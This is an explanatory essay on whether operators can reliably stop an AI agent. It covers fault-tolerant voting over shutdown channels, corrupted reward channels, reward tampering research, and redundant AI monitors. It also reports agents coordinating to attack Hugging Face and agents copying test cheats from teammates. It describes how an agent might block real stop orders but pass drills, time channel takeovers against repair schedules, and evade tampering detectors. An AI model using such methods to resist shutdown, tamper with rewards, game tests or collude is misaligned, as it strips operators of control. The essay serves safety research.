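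Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a gap between adaptive and oblivious adversaries in a more standard problem. Each reading consists of d numbers with normally distributed noise, and the task is to decide whether their true mean is zero or at least a distance α from zero. When d is very large, the number of readings required grows as dε²/α⁴ against an adaptive adversary, which sees the data and corrupts a share ε of the readings, but only as dε³/α⁴ against an oblivious one. With 1 per cent corrupted, the task therefore requires roughly a hundred times as many readings against the adaptive adversary. The gap disappears when the task is to estimate the mean. It also seems to disappear for tests that run in reasonable time, since these appear to need the larger number of readings even against an oblivious adversary.

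In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025), Lechner, Bie and Kamath constructed a family of distributions that a learner can identify when an oblivious adversary adds false data, but not when an adaptive one does, however much data the learner has. This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because the extra data the theorem requires grows with the number of values a data point can take, which is unlimited here. They call the example somewhat contrived.

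A designer with seven channels can't collect a larger sample of channels, so it is safest to assume that the agent gains from seeing the readings first. But an agent's activity log may contain millions of entries, so a reviewer who seals the log and then reads a random thousand gets the protection of late sampling.

### Corruption that moves between channels

The argument that worst-case bounds cover adaptive adversaries does not hold for mobile ones, because a mobile adversary may corrupt more than f channels in total during a run. Fischer and Parter credit Ostrovsky and Yung with introducing this kind of adversary, which resembles a virus that infects one machine while repair crews or security software clean another.

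Most of the theory concerns corrupted parties, such as aggregators or the servers that store orders. When the adversary leaves a party, the party again runs its original program, which is kept in memory the adversary can't alter, but its stored data may be wrong. The number of parties needed depends on what this recovered party does in the next round. The table gives bounds for four models, each named after a researcher who studied it. *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2016) proves the bounds for agreeing on a value to within a small margin, and *Tight Mobile Byzantine Tolerant Atomic Storage* (Bonomi, Del Pozzo and Potop-Butucaru, 2015) proves the bounds for retrieving a stored value. The last column shows how many simultaneous faults seven parties can tolerate.

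| Model | What a recovered party does next | Agreement | Stored value | Seven parties tolerate (agreement / stored value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman | nothing harmful, because the adversary moves only as messages travel | n > 3f | n > 2f | 2 / 3 |
| Garay | knows it was corrupted and stays silent for a round | n > 4f | n > 3f | 1 / 2 |
| Bonnet | doesn't know, and sends everyone the same wrong value | n > 5f | n > 4f | 1 / 1 |
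| Sasaki | doesn't know, and sends different wrong values that the adversary left behind | n > 6f | n > 4f | 1 / 1 |

The agreement bounds all come from one formula for mixed faults, n > 3a + 2s + b, where a parties may send different messages to different receivers, s parties send the same false value to everyone, and b parties fail in a way that everyone can detect. In each round the adversary occupies f parties, so a = f, and up to f more have just recovered. If the recovered parties know they were corrupted, they can stay silent, which counts as a detectable fault and adds f to the requirement. If they don't know, they send the same false value to everyone, which adds 2f because each one removes a correct vote and adds a wrong one that the honest parties must outweigh. If the adversary left them different messages to send to different receivers, they are as harmful as occupied parties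 and add 3f.

The bounds for stored values follow from counting copies. Suppose several servers hold the operator's latest unsigned order, and a device requests it from all of them. In Garay's model, f servers return false copies and f return nothing, so the n − 2f correct copies must outnumber the f false ones. If recovered servers can't detect that they were corrupted, the correct copies must outnumber up to 2f matching false ones.

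These bounds also depend on the servers repairing their data in every round. In the storage protocol, the servers send each other their stored values, and each adopts any value that enough of them report. With nine servers and f = 2, the adversary may occupy two servers and have left false data on two others, but those two recover the correct value from the remaining five before the round ends. Without this exchange, the adversary could overwrite the data on all nine within five rounds.

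The limit is looser if the temporary faults are unrelated to the permanent ones. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) describes a protocol that tolerates nearly a third of its parties being Byzantine and about another sixth suffering temporary faults. But its proof assumes that the Byzantine parties don't control the temporarily faulty ones, which would be false if a single agent controlled both.

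### Small biases that build up

A related attack can occur when a machine-learning model is trained across many computers. In each round, every computer (called a worker) uses its own data to suggest a change to the model, and a server combines the suggestions, perhaps by taking their median. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) analysed attacks in which corrupted workers add a small bias to every suggestion in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. The server can't detect the bias in any one round because honest suggestions vary so much, but the bias builds up because it always pushes in the same direction. They proved that any method that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds can be left with a permanent error, proportional to the corrupted share of workers and to the variance of the honest suggestions.

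Their remedy was momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its recent suggestions. Averaging cancels much of the noise from honest workers but none of a constant bias, so the bias becomes visible. This works only if the same workers stay corrupted. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that no method is guaranteed to reach the right answer if the corrupted set can change in every round. They suggested registering participants in advance to prevent impersonation, but that would not stop an adversary from breaking into one registered worker after another.

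Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, studied corrupted sets that change less often. In one experiment, eight of 17 workers were corrupted at any time, and the attack moved to a new random eight at regular intervals. Momentum averaged over roughly 100 rounds failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, while momentum averaged over about ten still worked when it changed every 20. Averaging over many rounds exposes small biases, but it also retains false data from workers that have since recovered. Their method collects several suggestions from each worker within a round and uses nothing older. Over T rounds, it learns about as fast as methods for a fixed corrupted set if no more than about √T rounds include a change partway through.

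Random selection causes problems in training too, where servers often save bandwidth by consulting only a random sample of workers each round. Over thousands of rounds, some samples are likely to have a corrupt majority. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) says that one such round can destroy the whole training run. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) have the server reuse the last message from every worker it didn't consult. Since corrupted workers are a minority overall, their messages are then a minority too. In experiments with a fifth of the workers corrupted and a tenth consulted per round, this method was the most accurate, even where existing methods failed.

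Reusing old messages works in training because the right answer changes slowly, but a shutdown monitor has to notice sudden changes. Suppose an aggregator consults seven of 100 monitors at random each hour, reuses the last reading from the other 93, and stops the agent when most readings call for a shutdown. If the agent turns dangerous and ten corrupted monitors never report it, the aggregator needs about twelve hours to collect the 51 warnings required to stop it.

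### When a signal matters only once

A training run has thousands of rounds to recover from a mistake, but a stop order may have to get through at one particular moment. Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil (2023), in *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults*, proved that mobile faults make one-time messages harder to protect than stored values. In their problem, every working party must accept exactly one message from a sender, the one sent while the sender was honest.

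Suppose an honest console sends "stop", and an adversary then takes it over and sends "carry on". Now suppose instead that the adversary sends "stop" and leaves, and the honest console then sends "carry on". The aggregators receive the same messages in both cases but should accept different ones. The console can't help them by reporting when it was corrupted, because a corrupted console could send the same report. Stored values and agreement avoid this problem because parties can correct a wrong value in a later round. Making "stop" final whenever it arrives gives the right result in the first case but causes a false shutdown in the second.

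Bonomi and colleagues show that an adversary limited to corrupting one party at a time can still defeat the broadcast if it can move the fault faster than messages travel. It corrupts each receiver just after the message arrives and deletes the message.

If a channel fails at random, 100 successful drills give 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. The same record doesn't show that a channel under the agent's control will work when it matters, because the agent can let all 100 drills through and then block the real order. Drills would catch this only if the agent couldn't tell them from real orders. That is difficult to arrange, because the agent knows what it has been doing and can infer that a stop order arriving just after it has copied itself to another server is probably real.

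The operator can depend less on any one moment by repeating the order until the agent stops, so that the agent has to keep blocking it. An expiring permission reduces this dependence further, because the agent needs a renewal whenever the permission runs out.

Periodic repair, such as reinstalling a channel's software and changing its keys, can remove undetected corruption. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) modelled this as a game in which an attacker and a defender secretly take control of a resource from each other. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses a simple version in which each side acts at regular intervals, starting at a random time. If the operator repairs a channel every D hours and the attacker takes it every A hours, with D less than A, each takeover lasts D/2 hours on average, so the attacker holds the channel for a share D/(2A) of the time. That share is one-fourteenth with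 daily repairs and weekly takeovers. With weekly repairs and daily takeovers, the operator holds the channel for only one-fourteenth of the time.

*FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes an extension called FlipThem, in which the attacker must control either all of several resources or at least one. A majority rule over seven channels falls between these cases, because the attacker needs four. If the attacker held each channel one-fourteenth of the time, independently of the others, it would hold four or more about 1/1,300 of the time. But an agent that coordinates its takeovers can make them overlap, and so hold a majority more often.

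Whether a regular repair schedule is wise depends on what the attacker wants. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) proves that, in its model, regular repair can be a best response even if the attacker sees every repair. But *QFlip* (2019) reports that van Dijk and colleagues found an attack that adapts to what it learns during play and is a dominant strategy against regular repair. Games of this kind generally reward players for time in control, with a deduction for each move. An agent that needs the channels for only one hour would care more about the most channels it can hold at once than about its average share of time in control.

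That number depends on how fast the agent corrupts channels and how often the operator repairs them. Suppose each takeover takes the agent ten hours, and a repair undoes any progress. If the agent works on one channel at a time and the operator repairs each channel daily, the agent can never hold more than two at once, so a majority rule over seven channels still works. If a takeover takes only five hours, the agent can hold four, a majority, and defeat the rule.

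An agent that runs many copies of itself could attack all seven channels at once. If the operator repairs them all together, the agent holds all seven from ten hours after each repair until the next one, so the repairs must be no more than ten hours apart. If the operator instead repairs one channel at a time, at evenly spaced intervals, the agent never holds more than three at once as long as each channel is repaired at least every 17.5 hours. Castro and Liskov used this kind of rotation in their replicated system, which can survive any number of failures over its lifetime if fewer than a third of its computers fail within a short window.

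These intervals assume that every takeover takes as long as the first. If reinstalling the software also restores the flaw that let the agent in, the next takeover may take minutes, and no practical repair schedule would keep up.

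## What a learner can recover from corrupted reward observations

In the arrangements described so far, a separate device reads the channels and decides whether the agent must stop. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error using numerical rewards, the agent reads the channel itself. The rewards are meant to reflect what its designers want, but they can be wrong. Theorists have worked out when such an agent can still recover the true rewards. The conditions include the same count, 2f + 1, that protects an unsigned stop order, but also others that an agent avoiding shutdown would not meet.

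### True and observed rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model the world as a finite set of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another with fixed probabilities. Every state s has a true reward R(s), between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want, and an observed reward R̂(s), which is what the agent receives. A corruption function C_s links the two:

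R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

C_s leaves the true reward unchanged in an honest state but can turn it into any other reward in a corrupt state. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. There, the robot observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is, so C_s(r) = 1 for every r.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its regret in a given world is the total true reward the best policy for that world would collect, minus the total the policy itself collects. Because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst regret over a class of possible worlds.

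This kind of corruption is harder to handle than noise because the agent can't average it away. The robot observes a reward of 1 every time it visits the shower. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies an easier case, in which an adversary corrupts only some of the observations of each state and action. If the rewards have no noise, the median of repeated observations recovers the true reward exactly. If they are noisy, then much as with the trimmed mean, an error proportional to σ√ε can remain, where σ measures the noise and ε is the share of observations that are corrupted.

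### The no-free-lunch theorem

If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, no policy's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst policy there is. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing every world with a mirror image, in which each state's true reward is 1 − R(s) instead of R(s). The mirror world has the corruption function

C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x),

which reverses the reward again before corrupting it. The observed reward is therefore the same in both worlds, since C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)). The agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both.

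Each step earns R(s) in one world and 1 − R(s) in the other, so over t steps the agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. In the original world, let M be the highest possible total, m the lowest, and G the total the agent collects. Its regret there is M − G. In the mirror world, the highest possible total is t − m and the agent collects t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of that. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, choosing an original world where this gap is largest gives the theorem.

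The robot could decide that the shower reward is too high to be genuine and bake cakes instead. But it would then do badly in a world where the shower reward was genuine and the cake reward was corrupt.

### Why a limit on corrupt states is not enough

Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most q states are corrupt, much as a designer assumes that at most f channels are. They also make the environment easy for the agent, which can reach every state, stay in any of them, and find high true rewards in many. An observed-reward agent maximises the reward it receives, while a true-reward agent treats that reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects given its prior beliefs. Even under these assumptions, both agents can do almost as badly as possible with only two corrupt states.

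Suppose there are ten states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. After exploring, the observed-reward agent settles in the state that shows 1. If that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1, the agent collects 0.1 per step instead of 1. The true-reward agent might be more suspicious and settle in the state that shows 0.7. But in another possible world, that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The agent would observe the same rewards there, so it would make the same choice. The proof requires only that the agent's beliefs lead it to prefer some particular state.

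The worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n when n states are not known to be safe. This limit is 0.9 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred, even though 98 of the hundred have uncorrupted reward observations.

Choosing at random helps somewhat. A "quantilising" agent explores, picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward is above some threshold, and stays there. With the best threshold, its regret per step is at most

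1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

The upper bound on a quantilising agent's average regret is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, but 0.69 if two in ten are. In an experiment on a small grid, four squares had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01, while a quantilising agent averaged a true reward of up to 0.77. As with a random panel of monitors, the protection disappears if an adversary can corrupt states after the agent has randomly chosen one.

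### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so observations from other states cannot reveal that the reward is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues address this with decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s observes a reward R̂_s(s′) for a randomly chosen state s′, or a blank if s gives no information about s′. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot the true reward for standing in the shower. At most q states are corrupt, and non-corrupt states always give either the true reward or a blank.

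The agent can then learn every true reward, provided that it can observe each state s′ either

- from at least one state that it knows to be safe, or
- from more than 2q states.

In the first case, the agent uses the observation from the safe state. In the second, it takes the majority value, as with unsigned stop orders, because at most q observations are false and the true ones all agree.

For the proof to work, the agent must also be able to collect these observations in a finite time. Let D be the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the best route, and let a be the number of actions. From any state, the best route to a given state takes at most 2D steps with probability at least 1/2. An agent choosing actions at random makes the same choices as that route with probability at least 1/a^(2D), and if it doesn't arrive, the same bounds apply to its next 2D steps. On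 each visit, the agent sees one of the n states at random. The expected time to see every state from every other is therefore at most 4D · a^(2D) · n³ steps.

The paper's smallest example has two states, s₁ and s₂, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table lists the rewards of s₁ and s₂ in that order, and a dash marks a blank.

| Type of feedback | Observed from s₁ | Observed from s₂ | Possible true rewards |
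|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent knows that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that both states were corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0). The theorem doesn't cover this example, because it requires more than 2q observers per state, which here means at least three, and each state has only two. The agent learns the truth only because the two observations happen to agree. If s₂ had shown (1, 1) instead, the agent would know that one state was corrupt but not which.

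If the true rewards are learnable, the true-reward agent's average regret falls to zero. An agent could explore until it knew the rewards and then use a standard algorithm, whose total regret grows only about as fast as √t. The true-reward agent minimises expected regret over all the worlds it considers possible, so its regret can't be much higher than that agent's in any of them.

Even a well-intentioned agent can fail when too few states provide evidence about the reward. In another of the paper's examples, an agent infers the reward by watching a human act, but only one of two states provides any evidence, and that state is corrupt. The agent misreads the human's choices there and stays permanently in the state the human likes less.

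Hidden rewards do less damage than false ones. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies monitors that may hide a reward but never falsify it, which is equivalent to an omission fault. A single observation is therefore enough to learn a noise-free reward. If the agent can never observe some reward, its best option is to assume that reward is as low as possible. In the paper's example, one path leads to gold and another leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure. The agent can never see which, so it takes the gold.

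A single trustworthy observation may also help an agent judge a whole channel. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gives language models one verified record and asks them to diagnose a reward channel that may be corrupt. The models found it easier to identify a corrupt channel than to clear an honest one. Logic explains some of this imbalance, since one false report proves that a channel is corrupt, but one true report doesn't prove that the channel's other reports are true.

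### What carries over to shutdown channels

Most of the theorem carries over to a trusted aggregator, with each observing state corresponding to a channel and q to f. The theorem then gives the usual majority rule for 2f + 1 unsigned channels, and also shows that a single channel known to be safe can replace the vote. A channel that is uncorrupted but not known to be safe can't replace it, because the aggregator couldn't identify that channel.

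Ordinary feedback also fails here. If seven monitors each watch a different server, there is no second reading to check a corrupt monitor against, so they provide even less redundancy than the power meters that measured two groups of servers.

The theorem is much less reassuring when the learner is the agent that the operator wants to control. It relies on four conditions:

- the learner wants to know the truth and act on it;
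- corruption is a fixed property of each state, whatever the learner does;
- at most q states are corrupt;
- the learner visits the states from which it needs to observe.

Suppose the agent itself reads all seven channels to find out whether the operator wants it to stop, and at most three are corrupt. The theorem guarantees that it can find out. If the operator does want it to stop, an agent that wants to comply will stop, but one that would rather keep running may corrupt enough channels to prevent the aggregator from outputting the stop order. This would break the second condition, and probably the third, because q was a limit on the corruption that existed before the agent acted.

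### Agents that prefer the false signal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares the incentives of these two kinds of agent. In its example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds, but the program that computes the reward initially favours rocks. The agent can visit the user to have this corrected, or it can change the program itself. An agent that maximises observed reward does best by changing the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then pushing both into the goal area.

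A "direct learner" instead tries to maximise the intended reward and treats whatever the user provides as evidence about it. If the agent knows the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible. The paper shows that a direct learner's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative, assuming the evidence does not directly affect the reward or the rest of the world and provides information only about the intended reward.

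An incentive to gather information can be harmful, since an agent might interrogate the user by force. The designer of a direct learner must also specify how the evidence relates to the intended reward. If the designer assumes the evidence comes from a reasonably rational user, the agent may draw the wrong conclusions from data it has tampered with.

An agent can also bias what it learns without corrupting anything, by choosing which sources to consult. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother will say "banker", which earns a reward of 10, and the father "doctor", which earns 1, so the child asks the mother. The paper calls this kind of learning process "riggable". An agent that decides which shutdown channels to check could do the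 same by reading only those it expects to be silent. An aggregator avoids the problem if it reads every channel regardless of what the agent does.

### When the agent's actions cause the corruption

Everitt and colleagues (2017) left open what happens when the agent's actions can influence the corruption. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) extends their model to cover this case. In the extended model, corruption depends on the state that the agent's action leads to, and the agent can influence every kind of feedback it receives. The paper counts interfering with an off switch as one form of tampering. Its simulator stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push like any other object.

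*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this simulator to test a training method. At each step, the agent takes one action and asks a supervisor about another, drawn independently from the same policy. It learns only from the supervisor's approval of the action it asked about.

Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next feedback. If the feedback rates the action just taken, tampering scores 10 and working scores 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so tampering half the time adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either action. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the agent learns to work.

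The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. Suppose instead that it adds 10 only to answers about tampering. Answers about tampering then average 5 and answers about working average 1, so the agent learns to tamper. Uesato and colleagues think the proof's assumption is too strong for many real settings. They also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate.

In their main experiment, agents collected apples in a room containing the blocks that stored their feedback.

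| Training method | Episodes with tampering |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% |
| Approval of the action taken (two algorithms) | 18% and 26% |
| Decoupled approval (the same two algorithms) | 6% and 12% |
| Standard, with rewards the agent could not alter | 6% |

Much of the improvement came from approval alone. These agents maximised immediate approval instead of future reward, so they had no reason to seek out chances to tamper later.

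The tampering detector caught every case in tests on an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. A monitor's record against one agent may therefore be a poor guide to its performance against another that has learned to evade it.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops the short-sighted approach further by rewarding each action according to its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. In one test, an agent was supposed to push a single box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice. The short-sighted agent didn't do this, because blocking the camera increased the reward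 only in later steps.

By the same reasoning, this training would give an agent no incentive to disable a shutdown channel now to collect more reward later. But it can't prevent tampering that increases reward within a single step, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. In another test, cheating over several steps returned when approval came from simulating the outcome instead of from the overseer's judgement.

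Neither method increases the number of corrupt observers a learner can tolerate. Both methods reduce the incentive to create corruption during training, but an agent may in some other way come to prefer staying in operation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method only removes an incentive and doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

Other researchers have strengthened the adversary but kept the limit on how much it can corrupt. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees each human judgement before deciding whether to reverse it, and the learner can't ask the same question again. But the learner knows in advance an upper bound C on the number of reversed judgements. The adversary can freely choose when to reverse a judgement, as an agent attacking its shutdown channels would, but the value of C has to come from outside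 the model.

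## Whether the bounds hold when the controlled agent is the adversary

Every bound so far has the form "if at most f channels are corrupted, the right decision comes out". To get from there to the claim that an operator can stop an agent, a designer needs four premises:

1. At most f channels are corrupted.
2. The honest channels carry the operator's free and informed intention.
3. The aggregator is out of the agent's reach.
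4. Whatever receives the aggregator's decision obeys it.

If all four hold, the agent stops when the operator wants it to. The mathematics of voting doesn't establish any of them, and a capable agent that wants to keep running has a reason to attack each one.

### A vote among AI models

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) argues for relying on redundancy. It recommends giving each critical decision to 3f + 1 AI models, called modules, where f is the number that may fail or deceive. All the modules receive the same input, and the system acts only when at least 2f + 1 of them agree. Four modules can then tolerate one that fails or deceives, but they need about four times the computation of a single module. In a shutdown system, the modules would be monitors voting on whether to stop an agent.

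Two features of the design should keep the number of bad modules down. The modules are isolated, so a corrupt one can't interfere with the others and can influence the outcome only through its own vote. They also differ in architecture, training data, hardware and supplier, which makes a single flaw less likely to affect them all. The precedent is the Space Shuttle, whose four main flight computers ran in step and outvoted any that disagreed. Those four ran the same software, so a fifth computer ran independently written software to guard against a bug that could have affected them all.

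The design is appealing largely because nobody has to predict which module will fail, or how. It treats a deceptive model like any other Byzantine fault and doesn't depend on a single monitor. But deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee disappears if one flaw can affect more than f modules at once. They also warn that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision.

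Diversity also makes votes harder to interpret. Honest computers in Castro and Liskov's system always return the same result, but diverse AI models can honestly disagree about the same input. An agreement protocol ensures that the honest modules settle on one answer, but that answer may be wrong. In an example from the proposal, four of a car's five modules take an object on the road for a plastic bag and one takes it for a person, so the car drives on. If the lone module is right, the vote discards the only accurate warning. The proposal also suggests restarting or replacing modules that are often outvoted, which could remove the best detector. deVadoss and Artzt accept that a majority rule can miss a danger that only one specialised module notices.

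### What could justify a limit on corrupted channels

The theorems assume f rather than prove it, so something outside them has to show that the agent won't corrupt more channels than that.

The best defence of a limit concerns what the agent can reach, whatever its motives or abilities. An agent cannot corrupt a channel if nothing it controls can affect that channel. Designers can restrict its reach in three ways:

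- physical separation, so that no cable or radio path runs from the agent's servers to the channel's equipment;
- separate credentials, so that a password stolen from one channel doesn't open the next;
- no write access, so that the agent cannot alter the channel's software, settings or messages.

Suppose the agent's servers connect to the office network, the leased line and the management console. The mobile, satellite, radio and telephone channels end at equipment with no connection to those servers. An agent with complete control of its servers could corrupt only the first three channels, so a majority rule would still work with the other four. The designer can set f = 3 from a wiring diagram, without estimating how capable the agent is.

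Signed stop orders make the defence even easier, because one honest channel is enough to deliver them. The designer then only has to show that at least one of the seven channels is safe from corruption by the agent, which might well be true of a radio receiver wired to a power switch.

The argument depends on the diagram showing every connection, but the diagram records only those that people intended. An agent might reach the telephone channel by calling the technician and giving a plausible reason to ignore the next order. It might also find that two systems share a service that nobody thought of as a connection.

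Separation can't fully protect AI monitors either. A monitor has to read what the agent writes or does, so the agent always has some way to reach every monitor. Misleading text that works on one may work on several, even if the monitors can't communicate. deVadoss and Artzt say a key challenge is keeping an overseeing model free of influence from the model it oversees. Their design isolates the modules from one another, which doesn't solve this problem.

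### Agents that were not as isolated as intended

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show how an access inventory can go wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, explains how they got around the isolation that OpenAI had intended. METR found that the agents all fetched software packages from the same internal service. Nobody had designed that service to keep its users' activity separate, and an agent with the permissions needed to install packages could also leave messages for others.

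The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. Of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent joined. They generally recognised that the attack was outside their task, and METR found only one that declined to take part for that reason. A designer who had estimated f from the chance that a single agent would attack alone would have set it far too low.

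Replacing the service did not restore the agents' isolation from one another. Agents had exchanged messages through it in June. On 6 July, after an outage led to a security investigation, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. OpenAI approved restarting its tests the next day, and agents were communicating again within a day of starting. By 13 July, some had obtained administrator access to the service.

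The incident undermines the inference that agents can't coordinate because they were meant to be isolated. It doesn't refute the defence based on physical separation, since these agents shared a network service. It also didn't test diverse modules, since about 95 per cent of the agents ran one internal research model and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. METR suggests that the agents could understand one another's terse messages because they were copies of the same or similar models.

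The investigation's own monitors were also not fully independent. Three investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the episode and thought the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

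Both analysts erred in the same direction, so a vote between them would have added little. METR didn't notice any deliberate lying, but was not confident that it would have caught it if there were any. Monitors that run the same model are like channels that pass through the same router, so a cautious designer would count them as one vote.

### Cheating that spreads

The METR investigation had no comparison group, so it can't show how much contact between agents changed their behaviour. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the agents ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

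Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

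Adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's starting rate was high because the team instructions said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, which alone was enough to make many agents cheat.

Detecting cheating did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted one persistent cheater. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared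 with 2 per cent of the others.

A rough calculation shows how errors that spread between monitors could affect a majority vote. If each of seven monitors has a 7 per cent chance of going wrong by itself, and they fail independently, four or more fail together about once in 1,400 decisions. But if the monitors see one another's verdicts, and one bad verdict makes each of the others go wrong 94 per cent of the time, almost any single failure becomes a majority. At least one of the seven goes wrong by itself in about 40 per cent of decisions, so the majority would be wrong about that often.

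These figures come from agents writing code, so applying them to monitors is an extrapolation. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The cheating also didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is some evidence for mixing models, although Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did. A designer might not know in advance which models would resist copying cheats.

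Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they warned teammates early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from a teammate reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. The most effective protection seems to have been an empty shared record, where agents saw no one else's work. Even in teams of 256, only 2 of 159 agents cheated under that condition.

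AI monitors should therefore vote before they see one another's verdicts. This is simple when a trusted device collects the votes. Agreement protocols require the parties to exchange messages, but ordinary software can do this after each model has committed to its vote, so the models never need to read what the others wrote.

There is also a theoretical reason not to judge a group of models by testing its members one at a time. In the off-switch game, an agent that is unsure how valuable an action is can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the agent off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that if the agent's estimate of the value is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

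|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β),

where β measures how error-prone the agent believes the person to be. With σ = 2 and β = 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −2 and 2.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that if two agents would each wait when alone, they will also wait when together, provided the values of their actions simply add up. The guarantee can fail when the values combine in other ways. For example, two agents that each expect their action to be worth 1.5 would both wait when alone. If acting together adds another 1.5, then once one agent acts, the other's action is worth 3, so the other prefers to act without waiting, and vice versa.

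### The operator and the aggregator

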